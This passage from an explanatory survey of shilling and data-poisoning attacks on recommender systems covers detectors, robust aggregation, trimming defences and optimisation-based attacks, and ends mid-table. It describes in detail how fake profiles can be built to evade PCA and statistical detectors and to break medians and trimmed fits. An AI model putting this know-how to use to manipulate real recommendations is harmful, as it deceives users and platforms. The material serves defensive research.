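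The same reasoning applies to the random attack, whose ratings also agree less well with real ones. A bandwagon attack adds a few bestsellers, which slightly increases the overlap, but the rest of the profile is still random filler.

Some real users will look like fakes. A new user who has rated 20 films, ten of them hits, would share only about five films with an established user. Short profiles could therefore be removed along with the fakes, and so could the profiles of people who mostly watch obscure films.

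Fake profiles that resemble each other very closely can escape the detector, so the usual description in later work, that it relies on high correlation among fake profiles, is incomplete. If the two fakes in the table had a covariance of 0.9 instead of 0.1, all five users would have the same loading of 0.45 on the first component, and the detector could not distinguish the fakes from the real users. This example exaggerates the effect because two of its five users are fake, but a large enough group of near-copies can form a leading component of its own.

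The 2009 work by Mehta and Nejdl included a second detector that relies more directly on how alike the fake profiles are. It sorts users into clusters using probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA), a statistical model that explains each rating by membership of hidden groups. In a strong attack, most of the fake profiles end up in one cluster. Their similarity should make this cluster unusually tight, so the detector measures the average spread within each cluster and removes the tightest one. In tests it chose the wrong cluster about a fifth of the time, which limited its average recall to about 80 per cent. In weaker attacks, the fake profiles also tended to scatter over several clusters.

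### Detection rates and the choice of cutoff

PCA VarSelect did better in the same tests. It performed very well against average attacks of 10 per cent across a range of filler sizes, and similarly well against random and bandwagon attacks. It also coped with a mixture of all three, an advantage over a classifier trained on particular types of attack.

The tests set $r$ to the exact number of fake profiles, which an operator would not know. Precision and recall are then equal, because each missed fake means one real user is wrongly flagged, and a perfect ranking gives a perfect score on both.

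An operator who does not know the size of an attack could instead flag a fixed share of users, say a tenth. A generous cutoff makes high recall easier but lowers precision when the attack is small. On MovieLens 100K, a 1 per cent attack adds nine fake profiles to 943 real ones, and flagging a tenth removes 95 accounts. Even if all nine fakes are among them, precision is under 10 per cent and the system loses 86 real users. With a 10 per cent attack, the same cutoff flags about 104 accounts. If it catches 90 per cent of the 94 fakes, precision is above 80 per cent. When there is no attack, the filter removes 94 real users, three times as many as the DePaul classifier did.

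Some detectors avoid the problem by calculating how many profiles to remove. UnRAP, which researchers at University College Dublin described in 2008, ranks users by a suspicion score borrowed from the analysis of gene data. It assumes that the target is the film on which the ten most suspicious users depart furthest from the usual rating. It then moves a window of ten users down the ranking, one place at a time, until the target's ratings inside the window no longer lean in either direction. The users it has passed are suspects, except those who have not rated the target or who rated it in the opposite direction to the attack. UnRAP did particularly well against medium-sized attacks, where the performance of other methods dipped.

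An older filter works only on the neighbours that a recommender uses for one prediction. It splits them into two clusters and compares the clusters' average ratings of the item. If the averages are far apart, it treats this as a sign of an attack and discards the cluster whose ratings vary less, since fake profiles all give the target much the same rating. This filter also sets its own cutoff, but on a system with no attack it raised mean absolute error by about 10 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for the DePaul classifier.

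### Profiles that do not resemble one another

At about the same time, the DePaul group found that changing the recommender could also reduce the effect of an attack. They tested model-based systems, which make predictions from a summary of the data. One design sorts users into 30 segments and combines each segment into a single profile of its members' average ratings. It predicts a user's rating from the segments most similar to that user. An average attack shifted this system's predictions much less than those of an ordinary nearest-neighbour system. The loss of accuracy was small, with a mean absolute error of 0.75 or 0.76, depending on the clustering method, compared with 0.74 for the nearest-neighbour system.

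Cheng and Hurley (2009), in *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*, argued that model-based recommenders had looked robust in tests only because nobody had designed an attack for them. Those tests used attacks from research on nearest-neighbour recommenders.

A standard average attack does badly here. A 5 per cent attack on MovieLens 100K adds 47 fake profiles, and if they resemble one another, the clustering will put most of them in one or two of the 30 segments. Users whose predictions come from other segments will be unaffected. But if the attacker could spread the fake profiles evenly, every segment would contain one or two. That would be enough to promote a film with only ten genuine ratings, because at least 20 segments would have no genuine rating for it, and a single fake rating of 5 would become the average in each of them.

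Cheng and Hurley built their attack from profiles with low similarity to one another. On MovieLens, with an attack size of 5 per cent, it increased the number of predictions of four stars or more by 40 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for an ordinary average attack of the same size.

The same change makes the attack harder to detect. If the fakes scatter over many clusters, the PLSA filter has no tight cluster to remove. Cheng and Hurley reported that an attacker can also easily disguise these profiles from PCA while keeping them effective. This is probably because a profile made to fit in with one group of real users has ordinary covariances with that group's members, and so an ordinary loading. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, likewise report that PCA detection works well when attack profiles correlate with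 one another but is inaccurate when they don't.

An attacker can make fake profiles differ from each other and lose very little influence over the recommendations. In a nearest-neighbour recommender, a fake profile's influence depends on how closely it resembles real users, and fake profiles resemble each other only because they are all generated in the same way.

### Rating only popular films

Hurley, Cheng and Zhang (2009), in *Statistical attack detection*, traced PCA's success to two differences between real users and standard fake profiles: which films they rate and what ratings they give. The choice of films is the more obvious difference, because the fake profiles contain randomly chosen filler, while real people mostly rate films that many others have seen.

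This suggested a simple modification, the average-over-popular-items attack. The attacker still rates each filler film near its average but chooses filler films only from the most popular ones. The only extra information the attacker needs is a list of popular films.

In the invented catalogue, a fake profile with 50 ratings drawn from the 100 hits would share about 25 films with a real user, almost as many as two real users share. The fake profile's covariances then look normal and its loadings are no longer small. It also avoids much of the $n/50$ discount that Williams applied to users with few films in common, which halves the similarity at 25 shared films but cuts it to about an eighth at six.

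Popular filler weakens a push attack. In one comparison on MovieLens 100K, average-attack profiles filled with the 100 most-rated films put the target in only 3 per cent of users' top-10 lists at an attack size of 2 per cent. The figure is low because the prediction formula subtracts each neighbour's average rating from their rating of the target. Popular films tend to get high ratings, which raises an attack profile's average. If the filler ratings average 4, a rating of 5 for the target is only one star higher.

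Another attack in the same comparison also used popular films, giving 2 stars to the better-liked ones and 1 star to the rest. These profiles still agree with real users about which films are better, but their average rating is now about 1.5, so a 5 for the target is 3.5 stars above it. With the same number of accounts, this attack put the target on 65 per cent of top-10 lists. A third version, in which the attacker first queried the recommender to learn which films to rate and how, reached 34 per cent. A filter would probably notice profiles full of 1s and 2s more easily, but the results show how much an attacker can gain by adjusting the ratings once the choice of films no longer reveals which profiles are fake.

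Hurley and colleagues concluded that effective attacks could evade every detection strategy proposed by then, including PCA. They also showed that a statistical detector designed for such attacks could catch them.

### Detectors designed for a specified attack

Their approach rests on a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose the operator knows how likely a real user is to produce a given profile $r$, and how likely an attacker is to produce it. The detector computes the ratio of the two:

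$$\Lambda(r) = \frac{P(r \mid \text{fake})}{P(r \mid \text{real})}$$

The test flags the profile if $\Lambda(r)$ exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets according to the share of real users they are willing to flag by mistake. The lemma proves that no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more fake profiles.

This is a real guarantee, but it holds only if both probabilities are right. The operator can estimate the behaviour of real users from data, but has to assume a particular attack to model the attacker's behaviour.

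The choice of films alone shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the operator expects an average attack with 3 per cent filler, so that a fake profile has a 0.03 chance of rating any given film. If only 0.5 per cent of real users have rated some obscure film, its presence in a profile multiplies $\Lambda$ by 0.03/0.005 = 6. Ten such films, treated as independent, multiply it by about 60 million. A hit that 40 per cent of real users have rated multiplies it by 0.075. The average-over-popular-items attack produces profiles made up entirely of hits, so they look very genuine.

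Now suppose the operator expects that attack instead, with 50 films drawn from the 168 most popular. A fake profile should then contain each of the 168 with a probability of about 0.3, and no other films. A single rating outside the list makes $\Lambda$ zero and clears the profile, so this detector misses the average attack, which the first detector caught easily. The first detector in turn misses the attack that uses popular films, although each detector is optimal for the attack it was designed for.

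Hurley and colleagues used richer models than this, with parameters learned from training data. Their detectors were highly successful against random, average and bandwagon attacks. For the average-over-popular-items attack, they modelled rating behaviour as a mixture of bell curves, both with and without labelled examples. They left open whether an attacker could build effective profiles that are statistically identical to real ones. If so, $\Lambda$ equals 1 for every profile and even the optimal detector does no better than chance.

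### Returning to pairwise comparisons

Hashmi and Kim (2014) went back to comparing profiles with one another. In *Unsupervised detection of obfuscated diverse attacks in recommender systems*, they designed a detector for Cheng and Hurley's disguised profiles that separates fake from real users by the covariances between pairs of profiles. They reported high accuracy in extensive experiments, so the disguised profiles still left traces in the covariances, even though detection based on the leading components had missed them. The result covers only the disguise they built the detector for.

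A graph-based detector looks for a block of unusually high values in the table of similarities between users. It outperformed UnRAP on MovieLens 100K and did well against the average-over-popular-items attack. Filling fake profiles with popular films makes each one look more like a real user, but it also makes the fakes overlap more, because they all draw from the same short list of films. An attacker who wants to avoid both kinds of detector has to use popular films and keep the profiles different.

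The assumption that fake profiles resemble one another is still in use. *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) describes a PCA detector that flags any profile that correlates very highly with enough others. The operator sets the thresholds for the correlation and the number of matching profiles, and a correlation threshold that is too low will catch real users. The paper defends the assumption by arguing that it would cost attackers more to give the same filler items different ratings in each profile. This is hard to accept, because a script can draw a new random number for each rating at no extra cost, and an attacker's main expense is opening the accounts.

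## Robust aggregation by medians, down-weighting and trimming

Filtering requires deciding which accounts are fake, and it fails when the attacker makes them look real. Robust aggregation is meant to avoid that decision by limiting the effect of ratings that lie far from the others. The techniques come from robust statistics, where researchers have studied since the 1960s how to estimate quantities from data containing gross errors.

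### The breakdown point

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to move the estimate as far as they like. The mean's breakdown point is practically zero, because one sufficiently large number can move it anywhere. The median has a breakdown point of 50 per cent, since it stays within the range of the uncorrupted values as long as they are in the majority. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. If it discards the lowest and highest 20 per cent, its breakdown point is 20 per cent.

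A five-star scale limits how much any single rating can move the mean, so the mean shifts gradually as fake ratings are added. If fake ratings of 5 make up a share $\varepsilon$ of a film's ratings and the genuine ones average $m$, the mean rises by $\varepsilon(5-m)$. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the median barely moves at first and then shifts abruptly.

Suppose a site has 1,000 real users, and 30 of them have rated a mediocre film. Six gave it 1 star, 18 gave it 2 and six gave it 3. An attacker opens accounts that all give it 5.

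| Fake accounts | Share of all accounts | Share of the film's ratings | Mean | Trimmed mean (20% from each end) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 14.3% | 2.43 | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 40.0% | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| 50 | 4.8% | 62.5% | 3.88 | 4.25 | 5.00 |

The median defends perfectly against five fake accounts. With 50, it equals the attacker's rating (31 would have been enough), and both robust estimates are worse than the ordinary mean. The fakes are still under 5 per cent of the accounts, far below the median's breakdown point, but they supply most of the ratings used to compute the median.

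The share of fake profiles among all accounts is the global contamination, and their share among the ratings of a particular item is the local contamination. With $f$ fake accounts, $U$ real users and $n_i$ genuine ratings of the target, they are

$$\text{global}=\frac{f}{f+U},\qquad \text{local}=\frac{f}{f+n_i}$$

Attack studies normally report the size of an attack relative to the whole user base, which is close to the global figure. Whether the median of an item's ratings resists the attack depends on the local figure, the share of that item's ratings that are fake. The average film in MovieLens 100K has 59 ratings. An attack of 5 per cent adds 47 fake ratings to the film it targets, which brings local contamination to 44 per cent for an average film. A few hits raise the average, so most films have fewer ratings than that, and any film with fewer than 47 genuine ratings ends up with a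 fake majority.

### Medians in a nearest-neighbour recommender

The operator of a nearest-neighbour recommender can replace the average of the neighbours' ratings with another statistic. Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2009), in *Rating Aggregation in Collaborative Filtering Systems*, compared the usual weighted mean with a weighted median and a weighted mode. To find the weighted median, the recommender sorts the neighbours by their rating of the film, adds up their similarities to the user starting from the lowest rating, and takes the rating at which the sum reaches half the total. The weighted mode is the rating whose supporters have the highest total similarity to the user.

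They tested all three on MovieLens 100K. The median and mode nearly always predict a whole number of stars, so many films tie for the top of a list and the recommender needs a rule for ordering them. One version put the film with more ratings first, and the other put the less controversial film first, meaning the one whose predicted rating would take more additional neighbours to change.

The table gives accuracy without an attack, with Pearson correlation as the similarity measure. F1 combines the precision and recall of the recommended list, measured against the films each user rated highest, and a higher F1 is better.

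| Aggregator | MAE | F1, ties go to the more-rated film | F1, ties go to the less controversial film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.581 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Weighted median | 0.631 | 0.292 | 0.206 |
| Weighted mode | 0.693 | 0.271 | 0.225 |

The mean has the smallest average error but produces by far the worst recommendation lists, so whether switching to a median worsens performance depends on which measure the operator cares about. Part of the median's advantage comes from breaking ties in favour of films with many ratings. Garcin and colleagues acknowledged that this makes the lists more accurate but less useful, because people are likely to like popular films anyway.

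Garcin and colleagues added 144 average-attack profiles, 15 per cent of the user base, to push 20 randomly chosen films. They reported hit ratio but not prediction shift. Far fewer target films entered short lists under the median than under the mean, and the median remained better in lists of up to 50. The mode resisted the attack best of all when ties went to the film with more ratings, but poorly when they went to the less controversial film. Garcin and colleagues concluded that the median "seems to largely solve the problem of shilling attacks".

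The median's breakdown point of 50 per cent can hardly explain this success, because 144 fake ratings would make up 71 per cent of the ratings for an average film in this data. Perhaps real users were still the majority in many neighbourhoods. Ties probably helped too, since a target film with a median of 5 only ties with every other film whose median is 5. The result may depend on details that an attacker could learn and work around.

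An item-based recommender averages the user's own ratings, which contain few outliers. Replacing the mean there made no noticeable difference to the hit ratio.

Garcin and colleagues also pointed out that the median is strategyproof, meaning that a rater who wants the final figure to be as close as possible to their own opinion does best by reporting that opinion honestly. This removes a reason for real users to exaggerate, but a shill who wants the film to have 5 stars still does best by entering 5 stars. Strategyproofness also does not prevent the shill from gaining by entering that rating from 50 accounts.

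### Giving large residuals less weight

Matrix factorisation has no list of neighbours to take a median of, so robust versions change how training penalises a bad prediction. The error on a known rating is the residual, $e_{u,i}=r_{u,i}-q_i^\top p_u$, where $q_i$ and $p_u$ are the item's and the user's lists of numbers. Ordinary training minimises

$$\sum_{(u,i)\in\Omega} e_{u,i}^2+\lambda\left(\lVert P\rVert^2+\lVert Q\rVert^2\right)$$

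where $\Omega$ is the set of known ratings, $P$ and $Q$ collect the users' and items' lists, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large values. Squaring gives outliers great influence. A residual of 3 stars adds nine times as much to the sum as a residual of 1.

An M-estimator replaces the square with a function $\rho(e)$ that grows more slowly. A common choice, due to the statistician Peter Huber, is

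$$\rho(e)=\begin{cases}e^2 & \text{if } |e|\le c\\ 2c|e|-c^2 & \text{if } |e|>c\end{cases}$$

This weighting multiplies the influence of any residual $e$ with $|e| > c$ by $c/|e|$. With $c=1$, a rating 3 stars away from its prediction gets a weight of one third, so it has no more influence than a rating 1 star away.

Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl (2007), in *Robust collaborative filtering*, built a matrix factorisation on M-estimators and studied its stability under noise and spam. They concluded that M-estimators "do not add significant stability to recommendation", although the algorithm could still give better recommendations than existing ones. This is stronger evidence than a rival's criticism, because they were reporting on their own method.

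The example of the mediocre film suggests a reason. With five fakes, Huber's estimator with $c=1$ gives the film 2.21 stars, compared with 2.43 for the mean. With 50 fakes, it gives 4.40, compared with 3.88. Each fake rating has limited influence, but their combined influence grows with their number, and at that point the genuine ratings are the ones far from the estimate.

Factorisation adds another difficulty. During training, a rating's pull on an item's list of factors is the weighted residual multiplied by the user's list $p_u$, and an M-estimator limits only the weighted residual. M-estimators have the same known weakness in ordinary regression, where they cope with outlying outcomes but an outlying input can still pull the fitted line towards itself. In a recommender, the attacker chooses the fake profile's filler ratings, which determine its $p_u$.

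### Dropping the worst-fitting ratings

Least trimmed squares goes further and ignores the largest residuals altogether. If $e^2_{(1)}\le e^2_{(2)}\le\dots$ are the squared residuals in increasing order, training minimises only the first $h$ of them, plus the usual penalty:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{h} e^2_{(j)}$$

The operator chooses $h$. The usual way to solve such a problem is to fit the model, drop the ratings it fits worst, refit it to the rest, and repeat until the set of dropped ratings stops changing.

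Cheng and Hurley (2010), in *Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization*, applied least trimmed squares to recommenders a year after publishing their attack with diverse profiles. They found it more robust than ordinary least squares and M-estimators. In their experiments it also outperformed earlier robust recommenders in both accuracy and robustness, without the usual trade-off between them.

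On a single film, the repeated trimming works perfectly as long as most users are real. With five fakes, the first fit gives 2.43. The five ratings furthest from it are the fakes, and dropping them returns the estimate to 2.00.

Now take the 50 fakes, and suppose the operator knows that 30 of the 80 ratings are genuine. The first fit is 3.88. The 30 ratings closest to it are the six genuine 3s and 24 of the fake 5s, which average 4.60. The 30 closest to 4.60 are all fake. The procedure has now discarded every genuine rating, and it settles on 5.00 with all remaining residuals equal to zero.

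### Leaving out suspected users

VarSelect SVD, which Mehta and Nejdl (2008), in *Attack resistant collaborative filtering*, introduced, drops whole users instead of single ratings. It first ranks the users with the PCA detector. It then fits the factorisation while giving the set $S$ of suspects no influence on the model:

$$\sum_{(u,i)\in\Omega,\;u\notin S} e_{u,i}^2$$

This is close to profile filtering, but an operator can treat suspects less harshly. Once the items' lists are fixed, the system can still calculate a suspect's own list from their ratings, so a real person the detector flagged by mistake still gets recommendations.

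Tests of the method measured the error on the attacked film rather than overall MAE, which an attack on one item barely changes. In one case $S$ was the true number of fake profiles, and in the other it was fixed at 7 per cent of the user base. The fixed share is more realistic, but like a fixed cutoff in detection, it removes many real users when the attack is small. It also misses some of the fake profiles when the attack is large. An attack of 10 per cent adds 94 profiles to MovieLens 100K, and at least 21 of them stay in.

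VarSelect SVD relies on PCA to identify suspect profiles. Fake profiles that PCA misses, such as those that rate only popular films, keep their full weight in the factorisation.

### Trimming users and items together

Hidano and Kiyomoto (2020), in *Recommender Systems Robust to Data Poisoning using Trim Learning*, wanted a defence that required no prior knowledge of real or fake ratings. They adapted trim learning, which Jagielski and colleagues had proposed in 2018 for linear regression. Their method looks for a set $A$ of $m^*$ users and a set $B$ of $n^*$ items that a factorisation can fit well together:

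$$\min_{P,Q,A,B}\ \sum_{(u,i)\in\Omega,\;u\in A,\;i\in B} e_{u,i}^2+\lambda\left(\lVert P\rVert^2+\lVert Q\rVert^2\right)$$

The algorithm starts with some choice of users and items to keep and fits the model to their ratings alone. It then fits a list for each user it left out, using only the kept items, and a list for each item it left out, using only the kept users. Once every user and item has a list, it computes all the residuals and chooses again, keeping the users and items with the smallest losses. It repeats these steps until the choice no longer changes.

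They tested it on MovieLens 1M with attack sizes of 5 to 20 per cent and filler sizes of 5 to 20 per cent of the catalogue, and repeated each attack ten times. The obfuscated attack in the table draws its filler from highly popular films and rates them around the overall average. The figures are the percentages of fake users trimmed at an attack size of 10 per cent.

| Attack | Trim learning, 5% filler | Trim learning, 10% filler | Trim learning, 20% filler | PCA, 5% filler | PCA, 10% filler | PCA, 20% filler |
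|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1 | 94.1 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 71.1 |
| Average | 75.7 | 93.8 | 100 | 0 | 75.4 | 78.4 |
| Bandwagon | 31.8 | 85.9 | 98.7 | 6.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Obfuscated | 33.3 | 92.1 | 100 | 0 | 11.1 | 71.5 |

Trim learning beat PCA in every setting Hidano and Kiyomoto tested. But they reported far lower PCA figures for random attacks than Mehta and Nejdl had, and did not explain the difference, so the comparison may partly reflect how they set up PCA.

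Hidano and Kiyomoto also gave trim learning information that an operator would lack. They set $m^*$ to the exact number of real users, and $n^*$ to the number of films minus the filler films and the target. The second setting makes sense only if all the fake profiles rated the same filler films. If each of the 604 profiles had its own random 5 per cent of the catalogue as filler, practically every film would have fake ratings, leaving no clean set to keep.

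Profile length may account for much of the improvement at larger filler sizes. The objective sums a user's squared residuals without dividing by the number of ratings, so a long profile tends to have a large loss and is more likely to be trimmed. The average user in MovieLens 1M has rated 166 films. A fake profile with 20 per cent filler contains nearly 800 ratings. Detection is weakest at 5 per cent filler, where a fake profile contains about 195 ratings, which is close to normal.

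Hidano and Kiyomoto reported only detection rates, not prediction shift or recommendation accuracy. This omission matters because the algorithm can remove real users and miss fake ones. A 10 per cent attack on this data adds 604 fake users, and the algorithm removes 604 accounts. In the weakest result, against the bandwagon attack with 5 per cent filler, about 192 of the removed accounts were fake and 412 were real, so 412 fake profiles stayed in the training data. If the target film had 100 genuine ratings, none of them from the removed users, about 80 per cent of its remaining ratings would be fake.

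### Why a breakdown point does not carry over to a factorisation

Some of these defences failed in experiments. M-estimators added no significant stability, medians made no difference to the hit ratio of an item-based recommender, and trim learning missed two thirds of the fake users in two of its own tests. Least trimmed squares did not fail in Cheng and Hurley's tests. The case against relying on it is theoretical, because a guarantee for estimating one number provides little assurance about a model that estimates thousands of lists at once.

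Sparse data weaken the guarantee first. If the users' lists were known exactly, estimating a film's list from its ratings would be an ordinary linear regression with one unknown per entry. For $n$ ratings and $d$ unknowns, no regression estimator that responds consistently to shifted and rescaled data can have a breakdown point above

$$\frac{\lfloor (n-d)/2\rfloor+1}{n}$$

With 30 ratings and 20 entries in the list, this is 6/30, so six bad ratings are enough, whereas a median would need 15. The penalty on large values limits how far those six can push the list, but the users' lists are estimates too, made from a mostly empty table.

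*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016) notes that research on robust matrix completion, which fills in the missing entries of a partly corrupted table, assumes that only a small portion of the entries or rows is corrupted. Fake profiles satisfy this assumption across the whole table but can violate it badly in the target item's column, where the attacker concentrates the damage. Many theorems of this kind also assume that the known entries are scattered at random over the table, but ratings are not, because people choose what to watch.

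Even when such a theorem applies, it may bound the wrong quantity. Suppose the theorem guaranteed that the root mean square error over the whole MovieLens 100K table would not exceed 0.1 stars. An attack that moves the target's prediction by 3 stars for all 943 users, and changes nothing else, adds $9/1682$ to the mean squared error. That is a root mean square error of 0.07 stars, so the attack could succeed completely without violating the guarantee.

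A proof about the best possible trimmed fit does not cover the fit the algorithm reaches, because matrix factorisation objectives are non-convex and training can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists elsewhere. Trimming makes this worse because it removes the ratings that disagree most with the first fit, which includes the fake ratings. In the example with 50 fakes, the genuine 1s and 2s were removed first.

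Finally, all these methods treat a large residual as a sign of a bad rating. Hidano and Kiyomoto explicitly assume that attackers find it hard to imitate real users, so the model will fit fake users worse. But an average attack gives each filler film a rating near its average, which is about the easiest rating for a model to predict. Suppose the model misses each of a fake profile's 100 filler ratings by 0.3 stars and its target rating by 3. The total squared residual is $100\times 0.09+9=18$. A real user with 166 ratings and a typical error of 0.8 stars has a total of about 106, so an algorithm that trims the users with the largest loss would remove the real user first. The 3-star error also shrinks during training, as the model's predictions for the target film move towards the attack ratings.

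*Poison tolerant collaborative filtering against poisoning attacks* similarly reports from experience that few of the defences that succeed in other machine-learning tasks are effective for collaborative filtering. The paper makes this claim to introduce a replacement defence, so the claim warrants some caution.

One theoretical result does concern recommenders directly. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* shows that nearest-neighbour methods can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while a class of algorithms it calls linear is relatively robust. A linear algorithm outputs a probability for each possible rating, and its output after an attack is a weighted mixture of what the genuine profiles alone and the fake profiles alone would have produced:

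$$P_{\text{attacked}}=(1-\gamma)\,P_{\text{genuine}}+\gamma\,P_{\text{fake}}$$

As a user rates more products, the recommender has more evidence about which profiles predict that user well, and the genuine part comes to dominate. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, approaches this behaviour as the data grow. The result therefore protects people with long histories better than newcomers. It also bounds only the average distortion over the products a user rates, so an attacker with a single target can greatly distort the predictions for that product without changing the average much.

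### Learned trust weights

Recent defences still down-weight suspicious data, but they learn the weights instead of calculating them from residuals. *Trust-GRS* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for recommenders based on graph neural networks. These models treat users and items as points in a network, link each user to the items they have interacted with, and compute a list of numbers for each point by combining its neighbours' lists. Trust-GRS first estimates the probability that a piece of data is fake, without prior knowledge of the attack, and then gives trustworthy neighbours more weight when combining the lists.

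Mu and colleagues tested this weighting on several datasets against 12 shilling attacks. In every case it substantially reduced the influence of the fake data, by up to 100 per cent, and preserved the original quality of the recommendations. This was a much broader test than that of Garcin and colleagues, who used only the average attack. But the weights depend on the estimated probabilities, so an attacker who can get fake data rated as trustworthy regains the influence that the weighting was meant to remove.

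## Attacks computed by optimisation, and training on simulated attacks

People designed the random, average and segment attacks by hand. An attacker can instead choose a goal, such as showing the target film to as many users as possible, and run an algorithm that adjusts the fake ratings until the result stops improving. The resulting profiles need not resemble any published attack, so a filter designed to detect the published ones may miss them.

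### The two-level problem

Fake ratings do nothing until the recommender trains on them, so the attacker has to anticipate the result of that training. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, therefore define poisoning as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

$$\max_{F}\ H\big(\theta^*(F)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(F)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal L(\theta;\,D\cup F)$$

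Here $D$ is the set of genuine ratings, $F$ is the set of fake ones, and $\theta$ is everything the model learns, such as the lists of numbers in a matrix factorisation. The operator minimises the training loss $\mathcal L$ without knowing that some of the ratings are fake. $H$ measures the attacker's success, for example by the target's hit ratio. To avoid attracting attention, the attacker must limit both the number of accounts and the number of films each account rates.

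Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a real system. There are about $10^{64}$ ways to choose 30 filler films from the MovieLens 100K catalogue for a single profile, and testing one choice properly requires retraining the recommender. The hit ratio is also hard to optimise because most small changes to the fake ratings don't change it, but it jumps when the target film enters a user's list. Attackers therefore replace it with a smooth score that rises as the target film gets closer to each user's list. They also let ratings take fractional values until the search is over.

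### Gradients and substitute models

If the score is smooth, the attacker can calculate a gradient to find which small changes to the fake ratings would help most after training. For example, an invented model might give each user $u$ a single number $p_u$ and predict that they will rate the target film $q\,p_u$ stars above their usual rating. Ten real users all have $p_u=1$, and each rated the film one star below their usual rating, so least-squares training sets $q=-1$.

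The attacker now adds one fake profile, which rates the film two stars above its own usual rating. The profile's filler ratings determine its number, $p_f$. If the real users' numbers stay fixed, training gives

$$q=\frac{-10+2p_f}{10+p_f^2}$$

With $p_f=0$ the fake profile has no effect. With $p_f=1$ it raises $q$ to −0.73, and with $p_f=3$ to −0.21. The profile gives the target the same rating in all three cases, so these differences come from the filler alone. At $p_f=1$ the derivative of $q$ with respect to $p_f$ is 0.31, so the attacker should look for filler ratings that increase $p_f$. In a real model, a computer calculates such derivatives for thousands of fake ratings at once, usually by approximating how training would respond.

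In 2016, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* used gradients to compute attacks on matrix factorisation. One of these attacks, projected gradient ascent (PGA), raises the target item's total predicted score over all real users. Later researchers often use PGA as a baseline.

An attacker who cannot calculate the gradient can estimate it by changing the fake ratings slightly, retraining the model and seeing how the prediction changes. Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018), in *Adversarial Recommendation*, did this on MovieLens 100K with 64 fake users, about 6 per cent of all accounts. They first produced realistic profiles with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one generates examples and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and then adjusted the profiles to do harm. In 53 of 55 trials they removed a user's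 top recommendation from that user's top ten. They were much less successful at lowering a film's average predicted rating among everyone who had not rated it. The average fell by a full star for only 6 of 29 films, and for another 6 it did not fall at all, because the fake users lowered some people's predictions and raised others'.

Both attacks assume that the attacker knows how the recommender works. A real attacker is more likely to have only a sample of ratings, which many sites make public. The attacker can train a substitute model on the sample, compute fake profiles that work against it, and rely on them also working against the real system. *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems*, by Li, Di and Chen, considers this the most realistic kind of attack, since outsiders can rarely obtain a system's parameters or other people's recommendation lists.

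### An attack on a neural recommender

In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) attacked neural matrix factorisation (NeuMF), which combines ordinary factorisation with a neural network that can learn more complicated relations between users and items. They converted all ratings to ones and zeros, so the model learned only from which films people had rated.

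Their substitute, which they call a poison model, starts as a copy of the recommender. They train it with an extra loss term that rewards recommending the target item to users, so it comes to resemble the recommender after a successful attack. They then choose each fake user's filler items from those this model predicts the user would like. They reason that training on users with such tastes would produce such a model. Each time they use an item, they reduce its chance of being chosen again, to keep the profiles different.

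The table below shows the percentage of real users whose top-10 list contained the target when there were 5 fake users for every 100 real ones. Each fake user rated the target and 30 other items. The Last.fm dataset lists the musicians that 701 people had tagged. "Unpopular" targets had fewer than 6, 10 or 12 ratings, depending on the dataset.

| Attack | MovieLens 100K, random targets | MovieLens 100K, unpopular | MovieLens 1M, random targets | MovieLens 1M, unpopular | Last.fm, random targets | Last.fm, unpopular |
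|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 2.16 | 1.18 |
| Bandwagon | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 0.94 |
| PGA | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 2.10 | 1.18 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.51 | 2.06 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 2.43 | 1.61 |

The new attack did best everywhere, but its lead varied widely. For unpopular films in MovieLens 100K it was six times as effective as PGA, while for random targets on Last.fm it barely beat the random attack. The absolute numbers are small. A hit ratio of 2.06 per cent means that 47 fake accounts put an obscure film in front of about 19 people, though none of them would have seen it otherwise.

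The attack needed little knowledge of the ratings or the victim's model. With only 30 per cent of the ratings in MovieLens 1M, Huang and colleagues still reached a hit ratio of 0.92 per cent for random targets, compared with 0.99 per cent with all the ratings. When the victim's neural network had a different number of layers from the attackers' copy, the hit ratio on MovieLens 100K hardly changed for random targets. For unpopular targets it fell from 2.06 to 1.41 per cent, which was still four times what PGA achieved. They also tried an attack in which the fake users did not have to rate the target. The older attacks then had no effect, but theirs still raised the hit ratio from 0.25 to 0.64 per cent. Defences such as Williams's control charts could miss such an attack, because they look for a film that suddenly receives many extreme ratings.

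### The same attack with a detector running

Huang and colleagues then put a detector in front of the recommender. Its first stage is a classifier that uses the features described earlier: RDMA, WDMA, WDA, FMTD and a version of filler mean variance. Its second stage counts the top ratings that the flagged users gave each film, treats films with more than a few as targets, and clears any flagged user who gave no target the top rating. They trained a separate classifier for each attack, on 300 real users and 300 fake ones from that attack.

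For random targets in MovieLens 100K, again with 5 per cent fake users, the hit ratio was 0.25 per cent with no attack and no detector.

| Attack | Fake users missed | Real users removed | Hit ratio with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.20% |
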